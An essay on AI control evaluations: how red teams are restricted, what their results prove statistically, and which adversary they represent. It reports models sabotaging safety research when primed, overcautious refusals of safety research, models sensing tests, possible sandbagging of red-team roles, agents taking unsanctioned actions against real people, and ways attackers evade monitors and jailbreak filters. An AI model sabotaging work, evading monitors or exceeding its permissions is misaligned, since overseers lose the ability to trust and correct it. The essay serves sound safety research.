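# How Much Freedom Red Teams Should Get in AI Control Evaluations

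## What an AI control evaluation is and how its red team can be restricted

An AI control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI system would prevent unacceptable outcomes if the system were trying to cause them. Those safeguards might be software that monitors the system's actions, limits on what it can access, or people who check its work. The evaluators assume for the test that the system is hostile, whether or not they believe it is.

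The question has become practical because companies now hand long stretches of work to AI agents, which are models that edit files and run programs as well as answer questions. OpenAI and Anthropic already run agents under a monitor, a separate model that reviews the agent's actions and flags dangerous ones, according to *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. The idea of testing such arrangements against a model assumed to be hostile comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published a method in 2023 and the wider argument in 2024, in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. Filan (2024), introducing an interview with two of the originators in *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, described the aim as ensuring that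 AI systems could not take over the world even if they were trying to. Actual tests usually involve much smaller harms.

Before a test starts, someone has to define the bad outcome as a specific event, such as customer records leaving the company, so that it is clear afterwards who won. The blue team then designs and runs the safeguards, and the red team plays the hostile system. *AI Control Needs Redteaming* describes the red team's job as designing models that cause harm by subverting the safeguards, and the result as the red team's success rate over a representative set of tasks. A referee sets and enforces the rules, though in a small study the same few researchers may fill every role.

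Evaluators use a red team because a hostile model might behave well throughout the test and badly a month later. The red team decides what the model attempts, commonly by instructing or training it to attack, and the test measures how the safeguards respond.

### Capability, propensity and control

People often fail to distinguish three questions about a dangerous act: whether a model can do it, whether it would, and whether the safeguards would stop it if it tried.

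A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A propensity evaluation tests whether the model would do the thing under the conditions in which people will use the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes the distinction between capability and propensity from earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues, observes that completing a task in a test is little evidence of when a system will attempt it. A control evaluation assumes the model will make the attempt and tests whether the safeguards would hold.

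One way to see how these fit together is to split the chance of deliberate harm, on some given occasion, into two terms:

P(harm) = P(the model tries) × P(it succeeds, given that it tries)

Propensity evaluations estimate the first term. Control evaluations set the first term to one and estimate the second with the safeguards in place. Capability evaluations usually leave the safeguards out, so they give a rough upper bound on the second term, provided the testers have drawn out the most the model can do (called elicitation). The two terms are not independent. A model with any foresight might try only where it expects to succeed, in which case a weakness in the safeguards raises both terms.

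Propensity is also harder to measure than capability, according to UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*. Measuring it well depends heavily on how closely testers can reproduce the conditions of use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the less certain a company is about those conditions, the more its evaluation has to rely on capability.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues), published by UK AISI in April 2026, shows how a propensity evaluation works and what its limits are. The team tested four models for sabotage of safety research: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and received a task that involved changing, improving or monitoring an AI model. The team varied the purpose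 of the research (for example, making a model less inclined to preserve itself), the method, whether the tested model was the one being altered, and whether it worked alone or with a user. Every scenario gave the tested model chances to covertly do the job badly.

Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 ran the scenarios. It played the human user, made up the output of the tested model's tools, and could rewind the conversation to try a different approach if the tested model refused or voiced suspicion. In the main scenarios, it was instructed to look for sabotage and to make the task seem to go against the tested model's interests. Nobody ordered the tested model to sabotage anything.

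An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs. People reviewed a subset of these and judged them all false positives, mostly cases where the model had a reasonable justification for a suboptimal choice, so the study found no confirmed sabotage. It did find that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused, objecting to the direction of the research, to taking part in their own training, or to the breadth of the changes. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less. Refusals can also hold up safety research, but the researcher can see them happening, and the study counted them separately.

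These results provide little evidence about whether safeguards would hold. The team did not evaluate any defence, and no model attacked, so a defence would have had nothing to stop. Souly and colleagues point out that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident it wouldn't be caught. Another problem was that models sometimes suspected a test. The Opus 4.5 snapshot mentioned this possibility in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. Both models could distinguish the sabotage scenarios from ordinary use when the team asked them directly.

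A model that suspects it is being watched may behave better than usual, which makes propensity results less reliable. Control evaluations largely avoid this problem. As a reply to *Why it's hard to make settings for high stakes control* explains, the evaluators have told the model to attack, so it hardly matters that the model knows it is in a test. This assumes that the model does its best. If it held back or declined the role, the safeguards would look better than they are.

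Propensity results also vary with the model and the setting. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, a follow-up that tested four newer Claude models in 297 scenarios, again reports no unprompted sabotage, and the refusals had almost disappeared in the two newest models. The testers then gave each model a work history in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. A company that based its safety argument on good behaviour would have to make a new one for each model. Safeguards that hold against a model doing its worst would support a firmer argument, but only if the red team really represented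 that worst case, which depends on what it was free to do.

### Four kinds of restriction

Every red team works under limits, whether or not anybody chose them. They fall under four heads:

- Knowledge: what the red team knows about the safeguards, the tasks and how the blue team will judge its actions.
- Affordances: what it is able and permitted to use, such as tools, accounts, network connections or a starting position inside the system.
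- Effort: the skill, time and computing budget that go into the attack.
- Rules: the conditions on conduct and scoring, including which targets and methods are out of bounds, what ends an attempt and what counts as the bad outcome.

The boundary between affordances and rules is not sharp. A referee can keep the red team off a server by withholding the password or by forbidding its use, and the effect within the test is the same. In real use, a hostile model could ignore the rule, but a missing password would still stop it, provided the company withholds the password there too.

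Effort is the easiest of the four to restrict without noticing, because every project has a deadline and a budget. Evaluators commonly cap the compute an AI agent may use in a test, and UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a 2026 finding that raising these caps changes the measured capability.

### A coding assistant inside a company

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI coding assistant to write changes to its software. A monitor reads each change and passes suspicious ones to an engineer, who can block them. The assistant cannot release software by itself. The bad outcome is the release of a change that would let an outsider read customers' medical claims. The company tests this setup on a copy of its systems that uses invented customer data.

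In the first test, the red team has the assistant's ordinary permissions and knows nothing about the monitor except that it exists. Its two members work for a week, and each attempt ends as soon as an engineer blocks a change. All fifty attempts fail.

In the next test, the referee changes only what the red team knows, giving it the monitor's instructions and a month of the monitor's past verdicts. Eight of fifty attempts succeed. The first test covered an attacker guessing blind, while this one covers an attacker that has studied the defence. Which test the company should care about depends on where it keeps the monitor's instructions. If they are in the same code store that the assistant works in every day, the blind attacker was never realistic.

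If the company restores the red team's original knowledge but changes its affordances, adding the account of an engineer who can release software, most attempts now succeed. These successes provide very little evidence about the monitor, because the changes go live without passing through it. The company has instead tested how well it copes once somebody has taken over a privileged account. That is worth knowing, but a manager who read only the success rate could easily conclude that the monitor was useless.

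An evaluation could also keep the other restrictions and change only the red team's effort, from two people for one week to ten specialists for three months. A one-week test will miss a weakness that takes a month to find, however clever the two people are. Calendar time may be a poor guide to what a hostile model could find, because a company can run many copies of a model at once, and together they might get through years of searching in a few days.

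The rule that ends an attempt at the first blocked change may decide the result. The rule is realistic if the company's engineers would shut the assistant down after one bad change, and dropping it would then give the red team chances that no real attacker would have. But if the engineers would take the change for an ordinary bug and ask for another version, the rule removes second chances that a real attacker would get.

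If the company had changed the knowledge and the effort together and then seen eight successes, it could not have told which change mattered, or whether it needed to hide the monitor's instructions or build a better monitor.

### Errors in both directions

A restricted red team can make weak safeguards look sound, and so can a red team that fails to think of the best attacks. UK AISI's description of research it would like to see says that current control evaluations rely on researchers correctly identifying and testing the most effective strategies. In November 2026 it reported a case study in which the choice of attack strategy could by itself make evaluations of monitors misleading. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international statement of research priorities in AI safety, states that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is typically only a lower bound on the worst the system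 could do. Restrictions lower that bound further. They can do so even when everyone can see them, as critics said of Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise whose referees constrained the opposing force.

Giving the red team everything it asks for can make sound safeguards look weak, as the insurance company's monitor did once the red team held a release account. A company might then scrap a defence that works, or spend money guarding against an attacker that does not exist. Control researchers disagree about how strong an attacker to assume. *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* grants that the earliest catastrophic risks may well come from models less competent and coherent than much control work supposes, and suggests that about half of the research should keep the stronger assumptions. That split seems reasonable for a research field, but a single company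 still has to decide which attacker to include in its own test.

An unrestricted red team can also do damage. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Testing on a sealed copy of the company's systems would protect outsiders from that, but the red team would miss any weakness that exists only in the live systems.

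## What a red team's success or failure proves

A red team's result can be strong or weak evidence about the safeguards. When all fifty attempts failed in the insurance company's first test, the safeguards might have been sound, or the red team might have known too little to beat weak ones. How much the result should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely fifty failures were with sound safeguards than with weak ones.

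Two probabilities are needed to work this out:

- q1 is the chance that the red team succeeds if the safeguards are weak.
- q0 is the chance that the red team succeeds if the safeguards are sound.

Here, a red team succeeds if it causes the bad outcome at least once in its whole campaign. Safeguards are weak if the attacker the company worries about could probably cause that outcome in real use, and sound if that attacker probably could not. Under this definition, q0 can be above zero because a red team may have advantages that the real attacker would lack.

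The likelihood ratio of a result is how many times more probable the result is if the safeguards are weak than if they are sound:

Likelihood ratio of a success = q1 / q0

Likelihood ratio of a null result = (1 − q1) / (1 − q0)

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds that the safeguards are weak by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The notation comes from Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, which is mostly about whether a model is dangerous, but the arithmetic is the same for safeguards.

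### Three red teams

Suppose the company starts from even odds, thinking weak safeguards exactly as likely as sound ones. The rates below are invented for illustration.

| Red team | q1 | q0 | Chance of weakness after a success | Chance of weakness after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0.10 | 0.01 | 91% | 48% |
| Well-matched | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% | 10% |
| Over-equipped | 0.99 | 0.90 | 52% | 9% |

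The restricted team rarely wins, and a win is ten times more likely against weak safeguards than against sound ones. A loss is expected either way, so it barely changes the company's 50% estimate that the safeguards are sound. The over-equipped team nearly always wins, so a win is little evidence that the safeguards are weak, while a loss would be strong evidence that they are sound.

The company is unlikely to get the informative result from either the restricted team or the over-equipped one. At even odds, the restricted team would win about one test in eighteen, and the over-equipped team would lose about as often. The well-matched team would win half the time, and either result would be useful.

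Some limits on a red team improve the test. If the real attacker could never obtain an engineer's release account, withholding it from the red team lowers q0 a lot and may hardly change q1. Limits that the real attacker would not face make the test worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when red teams have had limited access or resources.

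The starting odds matter too. If the company had good reason to put the chance that its safeguards were weak at only 10%, a win by the well-matched team would raise it to 50%, and a loss would lower it to about 1%. Two managers who agree about the test can therefore reasonably disagree about the safeguards afterwards if they started with different odds.

Some security researchers would object to giving null results any such credit. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that people can observe that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. A claim of security covers an open-ended future, so years without an incident may only mean that the bad outcome hasn't happened yet. This seems right about proof, but a company deciding whether to use an assistant for the next twelve months doesn't need proof, and Herley makes an exception for claims that name a time interval.

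Herley also concludes that defences pile up, because new attacks can always justify adding one but no observation can justify removing one. An over-equipped red team that wins whatever the safeguards are like would speed this up, since each win looks like a reason to add another defence.

All of this assumes that the test records its outcome correctly. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes automated red-teaming software that reported many successful attacks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that the simple scorers supplied with most such software catch about 90% of real successes but also wrongly count about 30% of harmless replies as successes. At those rates, if one attempt in a hundred really succeeded, only about 3% of the recorded successes would be real.

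Null results can be just as misleading. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which AI models attacked the same vulnerable system. An earlier draft put Claude Sonnet's refusal rate at 42%, but an audit found that all 91 supposed refusals were capacity failures in the service supplying the model. Counting such runs as failed attacks would credit the defences with stopping attacks that never took place.

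### How much a clean record can show

Kaur's main contribution is a limit, set before anyone runs a test, on what the test can establish. This limit, the evidential ceiling, is the largest factor by which one result could move the odds within a fixed testing budget. The ceiling for results that point towards safety is separate from the ceiling for results that point towards danger. Rescoring or regrouping the same raw results cannot raise either ceiling.

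The simplest case is a fixed list of n test prompts. Suppose a dangerous model would respond harmfully to a share p_u of them, and an acceptable model to a smaller share p_s. If the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the likelihood ratio of a clean record is:

[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

Kaur works this out for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If the dangerous model responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one to 1 in 2,000, a perfect score gives a ratio of 0.77. That lowers the chance that the model is the dangerous one from 50% to only about 44%. A single harmful response gives a ratio of 1.54 and raises the chance from 50% to about 61%.

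Turning the formula round gives the number of prompts needed for a clean record to bring the ratio down to a chosen value τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s)

If the acceptable rate is half the dangerous rate, halving the odds takes 138 prompts when the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, 1,386 when it is 1 in 1,000, and 138,629 when it is 1 in 100,000. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the feasible maximum, so the last number is too high.

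The choice of τ depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur's example is a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, that regulator needs τ = 0.01, which takes 915 prompts at a rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000.

Doctors use a rougher version of the same idea. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for complications that have not occurred in n operations: the upper 95% limit on the complication rate is about 3/n. For 520 clean prompts, the limit is about 1 in 173. A laboratory can honestly report that limit, but it is too high to reassure someone worried about a rate of 1 in 1,000.

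Treating the upper limit as the best estimate causes its own problems. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later predictions or decisions. They prefer that analysts state what they already believe about the rate and use all of that information.

Kaur finds that a single harmful response can still be evidence for the safer hypothesis, contrary to the common view that one failure always outweighs a clean record. At a dangerous rate of 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which strongly supports the safer hypothesis. A run with one harmful response has a ratio of about 0.15, which also supports it, because the dangerous model would have produced about five. This comparison concerns how often harm happens. If the question is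 whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, one reproduced example settles it, barring an error in the test, and a clean record provides little evidence.

### Discrimination and attack success

A hostile model could wait for the one task in a thousand where the safeguards are weakest, so a fixed list of prompts is a poor stand-in for it. Kaur extends the formula to red teams by replacing the two harm rates with q1 and q0. The results are much more favourable, provided that the team wins much more often against a dangerous target than against an acceptable one.

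With the well-matched team's rates of q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.10, which Kaur also uses as an illustration, one failed campaign moves the odds by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If q1 stays at 0.90 but q0 rises to 0.85, five failed campaigns move the odds by a factor of only 7.6. If both rates are 0.90, a failed campaign doesn't change the odds.

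Evaluators usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. A red team with a 90% success rate might be excellent at finding weak safeguards, or it might have an advantage that would defeat any safeguard, and the rate alone cannot show which.

Comparing success rates between tests is also risky, because the tests may not have measured the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) considers two attack methods that succeed 65% and 40% of the time against the same system. The first set of attacks succeeded more often, but whether the first method is better depends on what counted as success, which harmful goals the testers chose, what resources each attack had, and whether a person or a program judged the outcome. The paper likens a mismatch in these to comparing a two-year survival rate for one medical treatment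 with a three-year rate for another. The insurance company's tests had the same problem. The red team had no successes in one test and eight in the next, but it knew more the second time, so the results could not show that the monitor had got worse.

### What the arithmetic assumes

Kaur's formulas assume that trials are independent, but red-team attempts rarely are. Kaur counts a hundred attempts by one expert as a single trial if the expert adjusts each attempt based on the last. A second trial requires a different operator to start over with no information from the first. Kaur says evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by counting dependent attempts as separate trials. The insurance company's fifty failures all came from the same two people in the same week, so they look like one failed trial.

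Fixed lists have a milder version of the problem, because their writers often produce many prompts from one template. The usual correction divides the total number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

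Evaluators can estimate q1 with a positive control, a target they already know to be weak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences against inputs designed to fool a model, recommends building intentionally broken models and checking that the attack beats them. In a control evaluation, the referee could secretly disable part of the monitor and see whether the red team gets through. However, a planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one, which would make the estimate too high.

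Estimating q0 is harder because nobody has a set of safeguards known to be sound. Kaur suggests setting an upper bound on q0, which gives a cautious estimate of how well the test discriminates.

Errors in q1 matter a great deal. If the well-matched team would really beat weak safeguards only half the time, a loss leaves a 36% chance that the safeguards are weak, not the 10% the company thought. Repeating the test does not necessarily help. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the team has a blind spot and would beat weak safeguards only 10% of the time, the same rate as for sound ones. One loss then lowers the chance that the safeguards are weak from 50% to 17%, and five losses lower it to 9%. Further losses by the same team, however many, barely lower it more, because by then they are mostly evidence of the blind spot. A test by a new team with different habits would be more informative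 than a sixth by the old one.

A model that behaves differently when tested creates a similar floor. Kaur points out that if a model suspects it is being evaluated and uses a single strategy throughout, more tests will mostly measure that strategy. Rates taken from a cooperative reference model would then overstate how much evidence a null result provides. In a control evaluation, a model that held back its best attacks would lower q1 without anyone knowing.

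The test cases may also not resemble real ones. Finding no harm in one set of cases puts no limit on the rate of harm in another unless the evaluators can justify a link between the two. Kaur compared two benchmarks against 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, though, so the comparison does not show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

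### Why a failed test sets no upper limit on capability

Capability evaluations have the same asymmetry. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's capability but not upper bounds. If a model completes a task, it can do at least that much. If it fails, it might still have succeeded with more training, better tools or a different way of using it, and evaluators have no principled way to know when they have elicited its full capability.

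Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. Other testers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. A company that had taken 5% as the model's limit would have greatly underestimated it.

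In a control evaluation, the red team's best attack gives a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do, because a better attack may exist.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed attempt to bring out a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent. Kaur is more optimistic, and they disagree mostly about whether anyone can measure q1. Where evaluators can build a convincing positive control, as they can for many known kinds of software flaw, they can calculate how much weight a null result deserves. But nobody can build a control for an attack method that no human has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart's caution therefore seems the better guide for models that may exceed their testers in the relevant skills.

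A red team's failure to cause harm can justify a stronger conclusion when the evaluators have advantages that malicious users lack, such as versions of the model without safety training. If the evaluators still cannot cause harm, less well-equipped people probably cannot either, so long as nobody steals the model and gains the same advantages.

### The argument from a stronger adversary

That reasoning is a case of what is sometimes called a dominance argument, and it is the best reason for giving a red team more than any real attacker would have. Spelled out for safeguards, it has four premises:

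1. The weaker adversary's options are a subset of the stronger one's, so the stronger could do anything that the weaker could.
2. The red team had the stronger adversary's options and found its best attack, or one about as good.
3. That attack failed.
4. The company will use the same safeguards in the same way as in the test.

It follows that the safeguards would hold against the weaker adversary. If S is the set of attacks open to the stronger adversary, W is the subset open to the weaker one, and s(a) is the chance that attack a succeeds, then:

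max s(a) over W ≤ max s(a) over S

The best attack on a short list cannot beat the best attack on a longer list that includes it.

When the premises hold, one test covers many possible attackers, and accidents as well. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion uses. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. If a powerful adversary tries to make the system fail and cannot, that is strong evidence that it will not fail by chance either.

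A strong red team's failure implies that weaker attackers would also fail, and a weak red team's success implies that stronger attackers would also succeed. But a strong team's success is little evidence about a weaker attacker, who may lack the option that made the difference. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask people who attack a published defence to stay within the conditions that the defence claims to cover. An attack outside those conditions may be useful research, but it does not refute the claim.

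Premise 2 fails most often in practice, because a red team can have an option and not use it well. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences meant to stop attackers from fooling image classifiers with tiny changes to a picture. The attacker could see inside the classifier. Such an attacker normally follows the gradient, a calculation of which small changes would most increase the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences relied on making the gradient useless. This defeated the standard search, but pictures that could fool the classifier still existed. With better search methods, Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other.

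An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier has strictly fewer options than one who can, but often does better against defences that obscure the gradient, because the attack doesn't use it. Athalye and colleagues treat this as a warning sign. If a red team with more freedom does worse than one with less, it is searching badly, and its failure to find an attack should not reassure anyone.

Carlini and colleagues recommend other checks of the same kind. Success should rise as the attacker gains power and reach 100% once the attacker has no limits, and doubling the length of the search should make no further difference. If an evaluator skips these checks, the success rate may be low only because the attacker didn't try hard enough. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original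 testers had mostly reported success rates near zero. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), one defence's failure rate rose from 15.9% to 80.6% once the attackers adapted their attacks to it.

An extra option can also lead a red team to neglect a realistic one. Suppose the insurance company gives its red team the release account, and the team only tries to release harmful changes directly. Every attempt fails because the engineers notice every unauthorised release. The company can't conclude from this that an assistant without the account would do even worse, because the team never tried to get a harmful change past the monitor, which is the only attack the real assistant could make. Premise 1 holds, since the team's options included that attack, but the argument fails because the team never looked for the best way to carry it out.

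Sometimes giving the red team a new option takes another away, and then premise 1 is false. A referee might give the red team full documentation of the safeguards but move the test to a copy of the system where alert volunteers do the reviewing. The real assistant would know less about the safeguards, but it could wait until a tired engineer was reviewing. Each attacker has an option the other lacks, so a result against one does not prove what would happen against the other.

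The blue team may also have tuned its defence to the wrong threat. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that image classifiers trained to resist one kind of alteration were not guaranteed to resist other kinds and sometimes became more vulnerable to them. They proved that a trade-off between resisting different kinds must exist in a simple statistical model. Even a classifier trained against three kinds of attack at once reached only 50% accuracy under attack on a standard set of handwritten digits.

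A company could make the same mistake with a monitor. If the red team specialises in elaborate sabotage, the blue team might tune the monitor to catch it and end up missing cruder attacks. If the red team then tries more elaborate attacks and fails, the company learns little about whether a simple one would succeed. The company can avoid this by testing again after each round of tuning, with the red team free to go back to simple methods.

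Tuning against a strong attacker can also produce an impractical defence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People competing for a reward of up to $15,000 spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) looking for one method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none of them found one. But according to Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* page, the prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run, so the company changed it.

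Anthropic then opened a later version to the public for a week in February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part, and one team got through all eight levels with a single method. The result may have differed because the system had changed or because the new participants were better at the task. In either case, premise 4 was false for the later version, and the prototype's null result could not show that the later version was secure.

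## Which adversary the red team is meant to represent

Someone must write down which attacker a red team represents before anyone can judge whether the team has too much or too little freedom. At the insurance company, hiding the monitor's instructions from the red team was realistic for some attackers and not for others. An evaluator who skips this step still chooses an attacker, because any combination of deadline, budget and permitted tools corresponds to one, though perhaps not one that anybody is worried about.

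Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their own systems, usually start from a description of the adversary. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) write in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* that a useful test determines whether an adversary with particular capabilities, access and constraints can achieve particular objectives. For systems that include AI, they want testers to report the attacker's capabilities and success rate along with the weakness, since an attack on a model may work on one run and fail on the next.

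### Likely, credible and worst-case adversaries

An evaluator can define the assumed adversary as the most likely attacker, the strongest credible one, or a worst case stronger than anyone expects to meet.

For the insurance company, the likely adversary might be an assistant that slips in a harmful change when it gets an easy chance but doesn't study the monitor. The strongest credible adversary would have read every file the assistant can open, would perform as well as the model has in its best tests, and would leave notes for other copies of itself. A worst-case adversary might know whether the monitor would flag any given change before submitting it.

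Testing against the likely adversary sounds sensible, but that adversary may account for very little of the expected loss, which is a sum over all the attackers the company might meet:

Expected loss = Σ P(attacker appears) × P(it succeeds) × cost of success

If the likely adversary has a 10% chance of appearing this year and a 1% chance of succeeding, and would do $1 million of damage if it succeeded, the expected loss is $1,000. If the strongest credible adversary has only a 0.5% chance of appearing but a 60% chance of succeeding, and would do $50 million of damage, the expected loss is $150,000. A company that tested only against the likely adversary would measure only the smaller of these losses.

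Those figures are invented, and a real company would struggle to replace them with real ones. There is no long record of hostile AI assistants to show how a typical one behaves, so the "likely" adversary is largely a guess. Choosing a "credible" adversary requires a rule about what counts as evidence. Choosing the worst case avoids both problems. If the premises of the dominance argument are true, safeguards that hold against an attacker with every power also hold against one with fewer.

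### What cryptographers gain from the worst case

Cryptographers write their adversaries down more exactly than anyone else. Each of their attack models grants the attacker a specific power:

- Known-plaintext: the attacker has some messages together with their encrypted forms.
- Chosen-plaintext: the attacker picks messages and receives their encrypted forms.
- Chosen-ciphertext: the attacker can also submit encrypted texts and learn what they decrypt to, except for the one it is trying to read.

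A standard definition of security is based on a game. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, a referee picks one at random and encrypts it, and the attacker uses these powers to guess which one it was. The attacker's advantage is |P(correct guess) − 1/2|. The scheme is secure under that model if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing can get more than a negligible advantage. This definition doesn't require guessing the attacker's motives or methods. By convention, the attacker knows how the scheme works (Kerckhoffs's principle) but doesn't get the key, because no scheme would be secure if it did.

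In 1998, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* described an attack on RSA, a widely used cipher, combined with a standard way of padding messages before encryption. The attacker needed only a server that revealed whether each text it received had valid padding once decrypted, which is one bit of information. Version 3.0 of SSL, a protocol for protecting web connections, was vulnerable. Many people had thought chosen-ciphertext attacks were only of academic interest, because they assumed the attacker needed a server that would decrypt whatever a stranger sent and return the result, which no sensible server would do.

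The attack relies on a property of RSA, which encrypts a message m as c = mᵉ mod n, where e and n are public. An attacker who has intercepted c picks a number s and sends the server c·sᵉ mod n, which decrypts to m·s mod n. Valid padding starts with two fixed bytes, so if the server accepts the text, the attacker learns that:

2B ≤ (m·s mod n) < 3B

Here B is 2^(8(k − 2)), where k is the length of n in bytes. Each acceptance narrows the range in which m can lie, and the attacker uses the narrower range to pick the next s. For a 1,024-bit key, roughly a million queries leave only one possible message.

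AQtive Guard's *Chosen ciphertext attacks*, a software vendor's guide, explains that a server that reveals only whether padding is valid gives an attacker strictly less than one that decrypts on request, yet this can be enough to break the encryption completely. A scheme that met the chosen-ciphertext standard would have resisted this attack, because the standard already assumes the attacker can learn that one bit. This seems the best argument for assuming a worst-case adversary. Decryption on request was an unrealistic power, but anyone with a network connection had a small part of it, and people had not foreseen which part.

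The worst-case adversary still had only the powers that somebody had thought to list. The padding that the standard's publishers introduced in response to Bleichenbacher's attack was designed to resist chosen-ciphertext attacks, but software that used it could leak a different detail between decrypting a message and checking it. That leak allowed an attack that needed far less effort than Bleichenbacher's.

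Cryptographers also have two advantages over control evaluators. They can sometimes prove a result about every attacker with the granted powers, given certain mathematical assumptions, whereas a red team can only try some attacks. Better padding also takes little extra work, but an insurance company that wanted to withstand an assistant able to foresee every verdict might have to pay engineers to rewrite each change from scratch.

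### What a worst case costs

Estimates from nuclear security show how much it can cost to plan for a stronger adversary. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, proposed that plants prepare for stronger attackers. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, includes the estimates that the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, gave in response. The institute estimated that defending against one additional weapon would cost $1 million to $7 million per site at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. Defending against a violent employee would cost $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment and $5 million a year for staff, which comes to $325 million a year for staff across the 65 sites. The industry had reason to estimate high,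 but even half that amount is a lot to spend on one feature of one attacker.

Some defences are impossible no matter how much is spent on them. For example, some plants did not have enough land to keep a vehicle carrying the largest proposed bomb at a safe distance.

Like an over-equipped red team, a worst case can also make useful defences look worthless. The industry said one proposed weapon would make the bullet-resistant shielding at its plants obsolete. In a test with that weapon, a plant with shielding might do no better than one without it, even though the shielding would still stop fire from lighter weapons.

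A blue team that spends time on an improbable attacker has less time for simpler problems, such as an assistant that has kept permissions it no longer needs. This matters less where a single failure would be catastrophic. The US Department of Energy, for example, assumes stronger attackers at sites that hold nuclear weapons than at sites that hold only other radioactive material, because it considers the theft or detonation of a weapon far worse than a release of radiation. A company could likewise assume a stronger adversary for an assistant that can release software than for one that drafts documentation.

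### The design basis threat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) compromise is the design basis threat, a fixed description of the attackers a plant must be ready for. The description has been part of NRC regulations since 1979, according to the agency's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. The public version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, covers well-trained attackers who are willing to die, in one group or several, with automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. It also includes vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyber attack. The NRC keeps the number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bombs secret.

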